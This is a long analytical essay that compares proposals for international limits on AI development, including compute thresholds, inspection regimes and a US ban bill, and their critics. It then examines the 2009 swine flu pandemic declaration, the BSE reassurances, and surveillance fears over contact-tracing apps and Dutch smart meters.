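Recent proposals for limiting AI are narrower than a world government. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out a halt that could last decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so Thiel is right that Yudkowsky wants a worldwide stop. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law.

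| Proposal | Powers | Who would hold them | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's scenario | Constant recording of everyone | Police, with no particular world body | Blurred images and supervision of officers |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Set and lower limits on computation, and receive usage reports from the hardware | An international agency | Agency discusses the limits with member states, whose own laws enforce them |
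| Scher and colleagues | Ban large training runs, inspect data centres, restrict some research | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body | Each of the two verifies the other independently |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligence and its "precursors", and pause advanced development | A new US department | Congress and the US courts |
| Guterres's call | None until states agree on some | Whoever the states choose | Consent of states and "independent oversight", still undefined |

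The plan by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed and offers the most direct answer to Thiel's claim about keystrokes. It forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth of what the leading models require. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither. Anyone who owns AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.

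A rough calculation shows why the line is there. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them do 8 × 10¹⁵ a second and would need 125 million seconds, or about four years, to reach 10²⁴. A small cluster therefore can't practically break the ban, although it could reach the lower threshold in two weeks. Inspectors need to find warehouses full of specialised chips and don't need to check laptops.

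Other parts of the plan are more troubling. It would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would help people evade the agreement, and inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is harder to monitor than chips, and a government that may question scientists about their ideas could easily abuse that power. The plan also allows the coalition to "disrupt" development elsewhere if sanctions fail. Most countries would have little say, because Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The result would be closer to joint rule by two rival powers on one subject than to a world state, though that may not reassure people in other countries.

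The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act creates no world authority. The main objection to it is that it would outlaw systems people already use, an argument the libertarian magazine Reason makes in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). This is a serious risk in any law that bans precursors to superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. If speeding up AI research counted as a precursor, the ban might already cover Anthropic's models, which METR thought may have passed the company's early warning threshold for that capability. Sponsors who want a pause could accept that result, but voters who hear "superintelligence" will probably picture something that doesn't exist yet. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

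Guterres has the least power of anyone in the table. A Secretary-General can't make law, and General Assembly resolutions on limiting AI don't bind states. The Security Council can bind them, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its resolutions.

### Limits that keep the leaders ahead

Officials and commentators in Beijing are less afraid of a world government, which is Thiel's concern, than of global limits that the United States would write for its own benefit. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

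*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes several Chinese analysts. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, says leaders who find it hard to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down, and predicts that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade calls the talk of runaway AI "a packaged narrative for capital to protect its own interests". Two days later, the paper's own investigation, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), alleged an "ulterior motive" of keeping market dominance. The Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated the analysts' charge in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

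Part of this is true. Amodei openly wants to keep advanced chips from China, and wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy, fairly complained that Amodei wants restrictions on China now and its cooperation later. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, Zhou (2026) makes a careful case that Amodei's plan could preserve both the companies' advantages and America's lead, while the public has no part in the decision.

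The hidden part of the charge, that the danger is only a pretext, has much less support. Qi cites a Stanford report in which the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by just 2.7%. A narrow lead gives the leader a reason to want rivals to slow down, but it also makes a slowdown risky, since a rival that ignored it would soon be ahead. Qi's analysts also attribute the same aim to the executives who want a slowdown and to the officials who reject one. If both positions count as proof of containment, it is hard to think of an American policy that would count against the theory. Trump, meanwhile, had said that only China was happy about the warnings.

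Countries outside the two leading powers have a stronger grievance. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, people could keep using existing models, but a country without a large model of its own could not train one. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that member countries deny advanced hardware to countries that don't join. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and is meant to keep all other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. India has refused to sign the nuclear treaty for decades because it considers this division discriminatory.

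Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead", so it would be a poor way to secure American dominance. It would offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar exchange, in which the five recognised nuclear powers also promised to work towards disarmament. Many of the other members think the five have broken that promise.

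### Inspection without a world state

If Thiel is right, fear of a terrible weapon should produce a world authority. Efforts to control nuclear weapons are a rough test of this. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected it. States later settled for the IAEA, whose inspectors visit declared sites and report what they find.

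International inspections of nuclear and chemical weapons have not led to a world government, and nobody has used the inspectors to govern member countries. The inspectors have had too little power to do everything their treaties promised. North Korea expelled International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023, but it couldn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons after the country joined the treaty.

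Smaller abuses of international inspection have happened. During the 1990s Iraq accused UN weapons inspectors of spying for the United States, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors and had reason to discredit them, but the accusation was partly true. A country that admits AI inspectors to its data centres would be sensible to control what they can take away.

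Thiel's defenders can also argue that AI is harder to control than uranium. Programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed limit would gradually stop working. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 10²¹ after ten years, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues require any monitoring. The authority would have to lower its limits, as *Keep the Future Human* explicitly allows, or suppress research into more efficient training. Either way its reach would grow, and if dangerous AI ever ran on a home computer, Thiel's remark about keystrokes would no longer be an exaggeration. Supporters reply that the halt would give people time to make AI safe before then, though nobody knows whether it would be enough.

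Withdrawal poses another problem. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice, which protects it from a tyrannical inspectorate but also allowed North Korea to leave. If any country could leave an AI treaty, the treaty would be weak against the danger its drafters describe, but forbidding withdrawal would bring it much closer to what Thiel fears.

Many safety researchers share Thiel's fear of concentrated power. Scher and colleagues list AI-enabled surveillance and police-state oppression among the dangers of advanced AI, and concede that their own agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They think the present course is riskier because, if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, the first company or government to control it might become a power with no rival, without a treaty or anyone's consent. That possibility, which Thiel's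 five steps leave out, gives people who fear a one-world state a reason to worry about the race to build superintelligence as well as about international limits on it.

Thiel has not ruled out treaties. He told the Hoover Institution that trade agreements may be worth having if the negotiators don't believe in free trade and will fight over every term. Governments could apply this advice to AI by letting critics of world government help draft the inspectors' powers. These critics would probably insist on a clause ending the treaty after a few years unless national parliaments renew it, and on a short list of what an inspector may see.

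## The 2009 swine flu warning and the charge that it was made for profit

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, declared that a new influenza virus had caused a pandemic. WHO had no power to command governments, but rich countries responded by buying enough vaccine for most of their people. The disease killed far fewer people than many experts had feared, and within months politicians and journalists were asking whether WHO had raised the alarm to help drug companies sell vaccine. Critics would later make a similar charge against AI companies, accusing them of warning about AI for profit.

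### What WHO knew when it declared a pandemic

The fullest account of the decision is the World Health Organization's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a review by outside experts under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. Doctors had found the virus in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. WHO ranked outbreaks on a six-phase scale that measured how widely a virus had spread, not how many people it killed. Phase 6, a pandemic, meant that the virus had established itself in at least two regions of the world.

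That day, Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, said she expected the pandemic to be of "moderate severity", at least at first. She said the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully.

But some of the early figures were frightening. Of 899 people in hospital with the virus in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the eventual death toll.

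The pandemic was real, though mild for most people who caught the virus. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,000 deaths worldwide by April 2010, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, which is within the range for ordinary seasonal influenza. The victims were much younger than usual. In the United States, 87% of them were under 65, and children's risk of death was seven times as high as in a typical season.

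### Contracts that were waiting for a declaration

In December 2009, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and epidemiologist, introduced a motion called "Faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union. The assembly asked Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, to investigate.

Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, found that the vaccine manufacturers had an obvious motive. After an earlier bird flu scare, several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" for vaccine that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. The bank JP Morgan expected the manufacturers to make $7–10 billion in profit from the new vaccine. Cohen and Carter (2010), in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, asked whether the manufacturers had supporters on the committee that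 advised Chan, since "it was the declaring of the pandemic that triggered the contracts."

The 11 June declaration mattered less than Cohen and Carter thought. Declan Butler, a journalist at *Nature*, reported in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* that Britain, France, Canada and several other countries had placed large vaccine orders weeks earlier. The United States had ordered $649 million of the vaccine's main ingredient on 22 May. When Butler put this to Cohen and Carter, they replied, "You are absolutely right".

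The governments that ordered in May were also responding to WHO, which had declared an international emergency on 25 April and raised its alert to Phase 5 four days later. WHO may therefore have influenced sales, but because those orders came before the final step, there was little commercial reason to hurry it. Chan didn't hurry in any case. Several countries pleaded with WHO in May to hold off, and Fineberg's panel found that it had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. Some of Chan's own advisers thought she had waited too long.

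### Advisers on the companies' payroll

The accusers had much better evidence about conflicts of interest. In 2004 WHO published guidelines on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. Fred Hayden, an American virologist, wrote the part on antivirals, which told countries considering such drugs that they would need to stockpile them in advance. He confirmed to Cohen and Carter that Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. The experts who wrote two other parts had also taken money from drug companies. An earlier WHO plan, from 1999, credited a scientific working group on influenza without mentioning that Roche and other manufacturers wholly funded the group.

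The three scientists had declared their ties elsewhere, often in medical journals. WHO left those ties out of the guidelines, and Chan's office later refused to release its advisers' declarations of interest. A health minister who read the advice to stockpile therefore couldn't tell that its author was working for a company that sold the drugs to be stockpiled. That would have been worth knowing even if the advice was sound, and the evidence for Tamiflu was thin. Pekka Kurki, who had assessed the drug for the European regulator, told Cohen and Carter that trials had not clearly shown any effect on serious complications.

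Michael Osterholm, an American epidemiologist, told Butler that 22 scientists and officials had contributed to the guidelines and that it was naive to think three of them had controlled the result. He has a point, though each of the three wrote a part under his own name.

These payments are weak evidence of a plot to sell vaccine in 2009. Hayden's advice concerned a different kind of product, and he gave it five years earlier, when WHO was preparing for a bird flu that killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. The payments support the more modest charge that companies had cultivated the people who advised governments and that WHO had not told the governments. In its marketing plan, Roche set a goal to "align Roche with credible third party advocates". A company can do that without corrupting anybody, by paying for the research and travel of scientists who already think well of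 its drug.

WHO could reply that the people who know most about influenza drugs have usually worked with the firms that make them. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug promotion, suggested to Cohen and Carter that an agency could consult such experts but keep them off the committees that make decisions.

### The definition that changed on a website

Wodarg argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had lowered its standard for what counted as one. Until 4 May 2009, a page on its website described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO staff then removed the phrase and wrote that pandemics could be mild or severe. They did not announce the change, and WHO declared a pandemic five weeks later.

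A WHO spokeswoman said afterwards that the old wording had been a mistake, and Fineberg's panel agreed. The panel said that the official definition had always depended on spread alone, and that the old wording came from pages written with bird flu in mind. WHO also told Butler that it had finished revising its pandemic criteria in February 2009, before anyone knew of the new virus. If that is right, WHO could have declared the pandemic without changing the website.

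Still, the critics were right that the definition had changed. Anyone who looked up the word "pandemic" in April would have read that it meant enormous numbers of deaths, and in June WHO announced that one had begun. Flynn accepted that WHO might not have meant to speed up the declaration, but called the timing "highly inappropriate". WHO could easily have added a dated note explaining the correction. It did begin to date every revision of its web pages that month, but only after it had made this one.

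### The committee without names

Chan took advice on the declaration from an Emergency Committee of about 15 experts. WHO named only the committee's chairman, John Mackenzie, and said it was protecting the others from outside pressure. Mackenzie told Fineberg's panel that drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and worried governments would have pressed the members, as he had seen during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, another respiratory disease.

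That fear was reasonable, but WHO acted on it inconsistently. It published the names and summarised the interests of the members of its standing committee on vaccines, even though companies had just as much reason to court them. The secrecy also led people to suspect the wrong committee. David Salisbury, who chaired the vaccine committee, told Cohen and Carter that people had blamed his group for decisions it had no part in, and that journalists had subjected its members to "unfair personal abuse".

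WHO released the committee members' names in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, but WHO had not thought any of them serious enough to exclude anyone. One member, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees during 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which made one of the vaccines. The conflict was real but small. Critics had spent months imagining something larger, and WHO had given them no information they could use to check their suspicions.

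### What Fineberg's panel could rule out

The World Health Organization's review "found no evidence of malfeasance" and no sign that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. It largely agreed with the critics' other complaints. The panel wrote that WHO should have named the committee's members from the start, that it had no adequate procedure for handling conflicts of interest, and that the unannounced edit had invited suspicion.

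The panel also faulted WHO's communication. WHO stopped holding routine press conferences on the pandemic after it declared Phase 6, when it had the most to explain. Critics began to allege industry influence in July 2009, but WHO did not publish a response until 3 December. According to Cohen and Carter, Chan dismissed the allegations as "conspiracies", though they included a well-founded complaint about undisclosed payments as well as Wodarg's claim that the pandemic was fake. The panel advised WHO to admit its mistakes and rebut the false charges much more forcefully, since it had done little of either.

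The panel had unrestricted access to WHO's internal documents. It interviewed officials, advisers and company representatives, and heard critics, including Flynn, at meetings open to the press. The panel would probably have found any internal document in which WHO officials discussed vaccine sales as a reason for the declaration.

The inquiry was much less able to detect a private arrangement, because it could not compel companies to hand over their records or advisers to answer questions. It emailed the members of the Emergency Committee, and only eight of the 15 replied, along with one adviser. None of them reported pressure from outsiders, but a member who had taken a bribe would have been unlikely to admit it.

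There were also doubts about the panel's independence. WHO had set it up, and Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of its 29 members were on the roster of experts from which WHO had drawn the Emergency Committee. Mackenzie was one of the 29, so he would help judge his own committee's advice. In its final report, the panel thanks him among the members who "had to resign".

The review is therefore strong evidence against the claim that WHO officials knowingly sold a pandemic declaration, especially when combined with the delay and the dates of the orders. It can't settle whether WHO's advisers were biased, because people who have spent their careers on influenza, some of them with industry grants, may sincerely overestimate its danger, and no document would record that. The panel thought public health officials' ordinary instinct to prevent disease was enough to explain WHO's caution. That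 is plausible, but it is a judgement about motives, and a critic could disagree based on the same facts.

### Unused vaccine and a rare side effect

By December 2009, only about 10% of people in Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Ireland had taken the vaccine, according to Flynn. France had ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million. By March 2010 it had vaccinated 5.7 million people at a cost of €365 million, or about €64 per person, and 25 million doses were due to expire. *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* estimates that Britain spent about £1 billion on vaccine and antivirals.

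The accusation can't explain all of this. Wodarg introduced his motion in December, when many people had already decided whether to get vaccinated, and anyone whose neighbours had recovered within a week had a reason to skip the vaccine. Roughly 60% of Swedes took it, although they had heard the same WHO warnings.

Some people who followed the advice to get vaccinated came to harm. Sweden and Finland used GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine, Pandemrix, and in August 2010 doctors in both countries reported an unusual number of children with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning. Hanna Nohynek and colleagues found in 2012 that Finns aged 4 to 19 who had received Pandemrix were about 13 times as likely to develop narcolepsy as those who had not. The risk was still small, at about one in 16,000 vaccinated children and teenagers. Studies in other countries also found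 an increase.

Before the narcolepsy cases emerged, critics had complained that regulators approved the vaccines in a hurry and that manufacturers made governments take responsibility for side effects. Poland's health minister, Ewa Kopacz, had refused to buy on those terms. Her refusal looked wise after the cases emerged, but nobody knew of the narcolepsy risk in 2009. The cases are not evidence that anyone declared a pandemic for money.

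There are few good measures of how the affair affected trust. The most striking comes from France, where Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues compared national surveys and found that the share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general had risen from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. The surveys can't separate the effect of the accusation from the effects of the wasted doses or the mildness of the disease. Intellectual Property Watch's *Possible WHO industry conflict on pandemic flu under investigation* (2010) reported that Fiona Godlee, the BMJ's editor, told Flynn's committee that WHO's credibility had been "seriously damaged", but she offered no poll to support this.

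WHO kept its power to declare emergencies, has used it several times since, and now publishes the names of its emergency committee members. The accusation has persisted. In 2015 *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, citing Cohen and Carter, gave advisers' conflicts of interest as the apparent reason WHO had told governments to stockpile antivirals. In 2020 *Systems Thinking About SARS-CoV-2* revived the charge as a reason to be wary of official advice on COVID-19, and put the industry's earnings from swine flu at €18 billion, well above JP Morgan's figure. Early that year Wodarg himself said that the alarm over COVID-19, which went on to kill millions of people, was also exaggerated.

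### The opposite mistake over mad cow disease

British ministers had erred towards calm over BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that spread through British herds in the 1980s because farmers gave cattle feed that contained animal remains. Ministers told the public for years that beef was safe. The BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports that Stephen Dorrell, as health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef and later regretted the statement. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught the disease from cattle. By October 2000 more than 80 people, most of them young, had died or were dying.

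The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, rejected the conspiracy theory that ministers knew beef was deadly and hid it to save the farmers. It concluded that the government "did not lie" and that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers. Officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing a panic. But the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. It also found that scientists' view of the risk had changed over the years and that the public "were never told", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*. When the truth came out, people felt betrayed, and officials who had been sincere looked dishonest.

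In April 2000 the government handed food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which promised to work in the open. John Krebs, its first chairman, wrote in Science in Parliament (2005) that its board had discussed and decided every question of food policy in public. Between 50 and 100 people usually attended, and another 1,800 watched his last meeting online. Krebs contrasted this with the older habit of "decide, announce and defend". The board still meets in public, as the agency's *FSA Board Meetings* page shows.

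Trust in the Food Standards Agency grew early and has mostly lasted. FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003) reported that confidence in the agency's role rose by ten points to 60% in 2002, while the share of people worried about BSE fell from 61% to 45% in two years. Atkinson's *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (2010) put confidence at 63% in March 2010. The agency's *F&Y2 Wave 10 Chapter 1*, based on a survey from 2024–25, found that 78% of those who knew something about the agency trusted it to do its job and 1% distrusted it.

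It is harder to say how much the open meetings contributed to this. The agency commissioned most of these surveys itself. It was also new, and it took over as the epidemic among cattle was fading, so worry about beef would probably have fallen under a secretive agency too. Few people have ever watched a meeting, so if the meetings helped, it was probably because journalists and campaigners could attend and had no reason to write about being shut out. Only an experiment could separate the effect of openness from the other changes.

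### Warnings that do not come true

The reassurances about beef turned out to be wrong. A warning is harder to judge, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether the warner exaggerated the danger, precautions prevented a disaster, or everyone was lucky.

We can partly explain why the swine flu pandemic did not become a catastrophe. Mass vaccination was not the reason in countries where nine in ten people went unvaccinated, and Poland avoided a catastrophe without buying large stocks of vaccine. Luck clearly played a part, because the virus could have mutated into a deadlier form or become widely resistant to Tamiflu, but did neither.

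Some of the danger was overstated, though not always where the critics thought. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies risk, complained to Cohen and Carter that WHO had kept to an estimate of 2 billion infections after a winter in which only one or two people in a thousand in Australia and New Zealand had caught the virus. His figure counted only confirmed cases. Maria Van Kerkhove and colleagues later used blood tests from 19 countries to estimate that about 24% of people had been infected in the first year or so, which would be about 1.6 billion people if the rest of the world was similar. The early hospital figures were more misleading. Doctors test the sickest patients first and count the mild cases later, so a new disease tends to look deadlier at first than it is.

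A little arithmetic shows how slowly quiet years should change our minds about a warner. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that an agency raises false alarms for gain, in which case disaster never follows. Otherwise it is honest, and each of its warnings means a 10% chance of disaster. After one warning and no disaster, the chance that the agency is dishonest becomes:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22

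So a single false alarm should raise our suspicion only from 20% to 22%, and ten in a row would raise it to about 42%. But if an honest warning from this agency meant a 90% chance of disaster, one quiet year would raise it from 20% to 71%. How much a false alarm should increase our suspicion therefore depends on how likely the agency thought disaster was, and we can't know that unless it gives a probability when it issues the warning. Chan described the expected severity only in words.

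British officials' estimates of swine flu deaths ranged from 3,100 to a worst case of 65,000. Flynn wrote that they had expected 65,000, and compared this with the 360 deaths that Britain had recorded by January 2010. Even the lowest estimate was far too high, so the officials did overestimate the danger, but by much less than Flynn's comparison suggests.

Officials also have a reason to lean towards alarm, even if nobody pays them. Flynn notes that policymakers may choose what protects them from later accusations rather than the best solution. An official who fails to warn of a real pandemic may face a public inquiry, while a false alarm mostly costs other people's money. A false alarm also does harm later, because people remember it when the next warning comes. An agency could limit that damage by publishing, with each warning, the probability of the outcome it fears and the findings that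 would lead it to lower the alert. If those findings arrived, it would have to lower the alert or explain publicly why it had not.

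## Contact-tracing apps, smart meters and traffic filters accused of controlling people

WHO's critics suspected officials of spending public money for somebody else's benefit. Critics of measures that record what people do suspect instead that the authorities want to watch people in order to control them. They have said this about smart electricity meters in the Netherlands, governments' COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, and traffic cameras in Oxford. Some authorities answered only with denials and explanations. Others collected less data, let people refuse, or passed a law limiting what officials could do.

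### Where an app keeps its list of contacts

A contact-tracing app warns people who have spent time near someone infected. Each phone broadcasts a short code by Bluetooth radio, changes the code every few minutes so that strangers can't follow it, and stores the codes it picks up from nearby phones. The designs differ in what happens when a user tests positive:

- In a central design, the user's phone sends the health authority the codes it has picked up. The authority's server can match each code to a phone, so it works out who was close enough for long enough to be at risk, and alerts them.
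- In a phone-based design, the user's phone uploads only the keys from which it made its own codes. All the other phones download those keys and compare them with the codes they have stored. The check happens on each phone, and the server never learns who met whom.

A central server helps epidemiologists see how the virus is spreading, but it also gives whoever controls it a partial record of who has met whom. In April 2020 more than 170 British researchers in security and privacy warned in an open letter that officials might later use such a record for surveillance. They did not allege a secret plan, but the American survey by Trang and colleagues found that some people suspected one.

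Britain tried a centralised contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020 and abandoned it on 18 June for the phone-based design that critics wanted. The reasons were mainly technical. Apple restricts how ordinary apps use Bluetooth in the background, and in the trial the app detected 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. Apple and Google had built a phone-based system that avoided this problem, and they offered it only to health authorities that accepted their privacy rules.

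The new app launched in England and Wales that September. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a study of Twitter posts about it, reports that in its first months the app sent 1.7 million alerts and had 20.9 million downloads, fewer than officials had expected.

Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in 2021 how many infections the NHS COVID-19 app had prevented by the end of 2020. Their first method gave 284,000, based on the number of alerts, the share of alerted people who turned out to be infected (about 6%) and assumptions about how many stayed at home. Their second method compared neighbouring areas with different levels of app use and gave 594,000. With uncertainty included, the estimates ranged from about 100,000 to 900,000. The second method may overstate the app's effect, because cautious people are probably more likely to install it, and the first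 depends on guesses about how many people obeyed the alerts. Some of the researchers had also advised the health service on the app. Several of them worked on a follow-up by Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, which estimated that the app prevented about a million infections in its first year.

The app was therefore useful without a central list of contacts. It is less clear that the phone-based design persuaded anyone to install it. France kept a central design, and its app had fewer than 3 million downloads in the first few months. Downloads passed 10 million by the end of 2020, after an October relaunch that added features but kept the central design. The second wave of infections probably did more to increase downloads than any privacy protocol would have.

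The phone-based design did stop British officials from going back on it. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update that would have asked infected users to share the places they had visited. Health officials could fairly complain that two American companies were overruling a government on public health. But users who feared that the app would gradually collect more data about them didn't have to rely on a minister's promise that it wouldn't.

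Norway's first contact-tracing app, Smittestopp, stored both Bluetooth contacts and GPS locations on a central server. In June 2020 the country's data protection authority objected that the app was too intrusive, given that few people were infected and too few used it for it to help much. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health disagreed, but it suspended the app and deleted the data. In December it released a replacement that kept contact data on users' phones and did not record locations.

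### Singapore's promise about TraceTogether

Singapore launched its app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. The system was centralised but had privacy protections. The app recorded contacts rather than locations, phones deleted the records after 25 days, and the health ministry received them only if the user was infected. The government published the code so that programmers could check it. On 8 June Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told a press conference that the data was purely for contact tracing. Several other ministers gave the same "blanket assurances", according to a speech published by the opposition Workers' Party (2021).

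Pressure to join grew in November, when the government made 70% participation a condition of the next stage of reopening. It also handed out tokens that people could carry instead of using a phone. Participation was around 50% in early December and reportedly reached 70% on 21 December, according to a speech by the leader of the opposition (Singh, 2021).

On 4 January 2021 an MP asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, replied that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data, for criminal investigations". The power was older than the app, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether from it, so the ministers' promise was wrong when they made it. Publishing the code could not have exposed the mistake, because a programmer can see from the code what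 a phone sends to the ministry but not what the police may later demand from the ministry.

MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* reports that Balakrishnan said he had "misspoken" and had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his assurance in June. Ministers also disclosed that the police had already used the data in a murder investigation. On 8 January, the government admitted its error and promised a law in a statement on the website of the digital ministry (MDDI), *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) says the government brought the bill to parliament on 1 February under a procedure for urgent legislation. Parliament passed it the next day.

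The law let the police use contact-tracing data only for seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and officials who misused it could go to prison for up to two years. Until then, the police could have asked for the data in any investigation. But the law still gave less protection than the government had promised. Someone might have joined in June 2020 on the understanding that the data was for contact tracing alone, and the law now expressly allowed other uses. Balakrishnan took "full responsibility" for the error but said that it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021).

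People who had suspected that the police would get the data were right that the police had the power to do so, and the police used that power at least once. There is no good evidence that contact tracing was a pretext. An agency that wanted to follow suspects would have recorded locations and kept the records for longer than 25 days. The government's delay in correcting its promise is harder to defend. By his own account, Balakrishnan learned of the problem in late October, when a member of the public asked him about it, but the government did not correct the promise until January, after its drive to sign people up. Ministers may have spent those weeks deciding whether to change the law, or they may have preferred not to disrupt the drive.

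In *TraceTogether and police investigations*, opposition MP Giam worried that people would stop using the app. *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, an outside analysis from CSIS, made a similar forecast about trust. Use did not fall. Participation was 78% the day after the disclosure (Mothership, 2021). Balakrishnan told parliament in February that a few hundred people had asked the government to delete their data over the previous month, while several hundred thousand had joined. Participation later passed 90%.

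However, these figures are poor evidence of trust. From May 2021 people needed the app or a token to enter shopping centres, workplaces and schools, so even those who no longer believed the government had to take part. Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust in many countries, found that the share of Singaporeans who trusted their government also barely changed, from 76% in late 2020 to 74% a year later. But no pollster seems to have asked about TraceTogether itself both before and after the disclosure, so people may have kept trusting the government in general while believing its later promises about data a little less.

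Australia set its legal limit much earlier. In May 2020, within weeks of releasing a contact-tracing app called COVIDSafe, the country made it a crime to use the app's data for almost any other purpose. The law protected the app's users, but the app still failed. The health minister said in 2022 that it had found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed.

### The Dutch smart meter

In 2008, the Dutch government tried to make smart meters compulsory in every home. *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) describes the two bills it sent to parliament. Each meter would have sent the network operator a gas reading every hour and an electricity reading every 15 minutes, or about 43,800 readings a year. The operator could also have cut off the supply remotely. Refusing the meter would have been an economic offence, with a fine of up to €17,000 or up to six months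 in prison.

The government mainly argued that people would save energy if they could see how much they used. Bleicher reports that opponents called the devices "espionage meters" and feared that burglars, marketers and the police would use the data. These fears had a technical basis. Cuijpers and Koops cite research in which readings at four-hour intervals showed when a person was at home, asleep or cooking. Readings every few minutes or seconds could reveal the use of a toaster or a washing machine, and sometimes even which film was on the television. Fifteen-minute readings reveal less, but a burglar could still use them to tell when a house was empty.

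The remote switch and the prison sentence were both in the text of the Dutch smart meter bills, so nobody had to uncover a hidden plan. EDRi's *Smart meters* reports that the trouble began when Vrijbit, a privacy group, and the Dutch consumers' association "read the small print". The strongest complaint was about function creep, the gradual addition of purposes that the original one doesn't require. European law called for meters that informed customers, and the Dutch bills added fraud detection, network management and disconnection.

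After the data protection authority objected, the minister of economic affairs agreed that operators would need a customer's consent before passing hourly or quarter-hourly readings to energy suppliers. Suppliers would still get daily readings automatically, and the meter would still be compulsory. The authority was satisfied, and the lower house passed both bills in July 2008.

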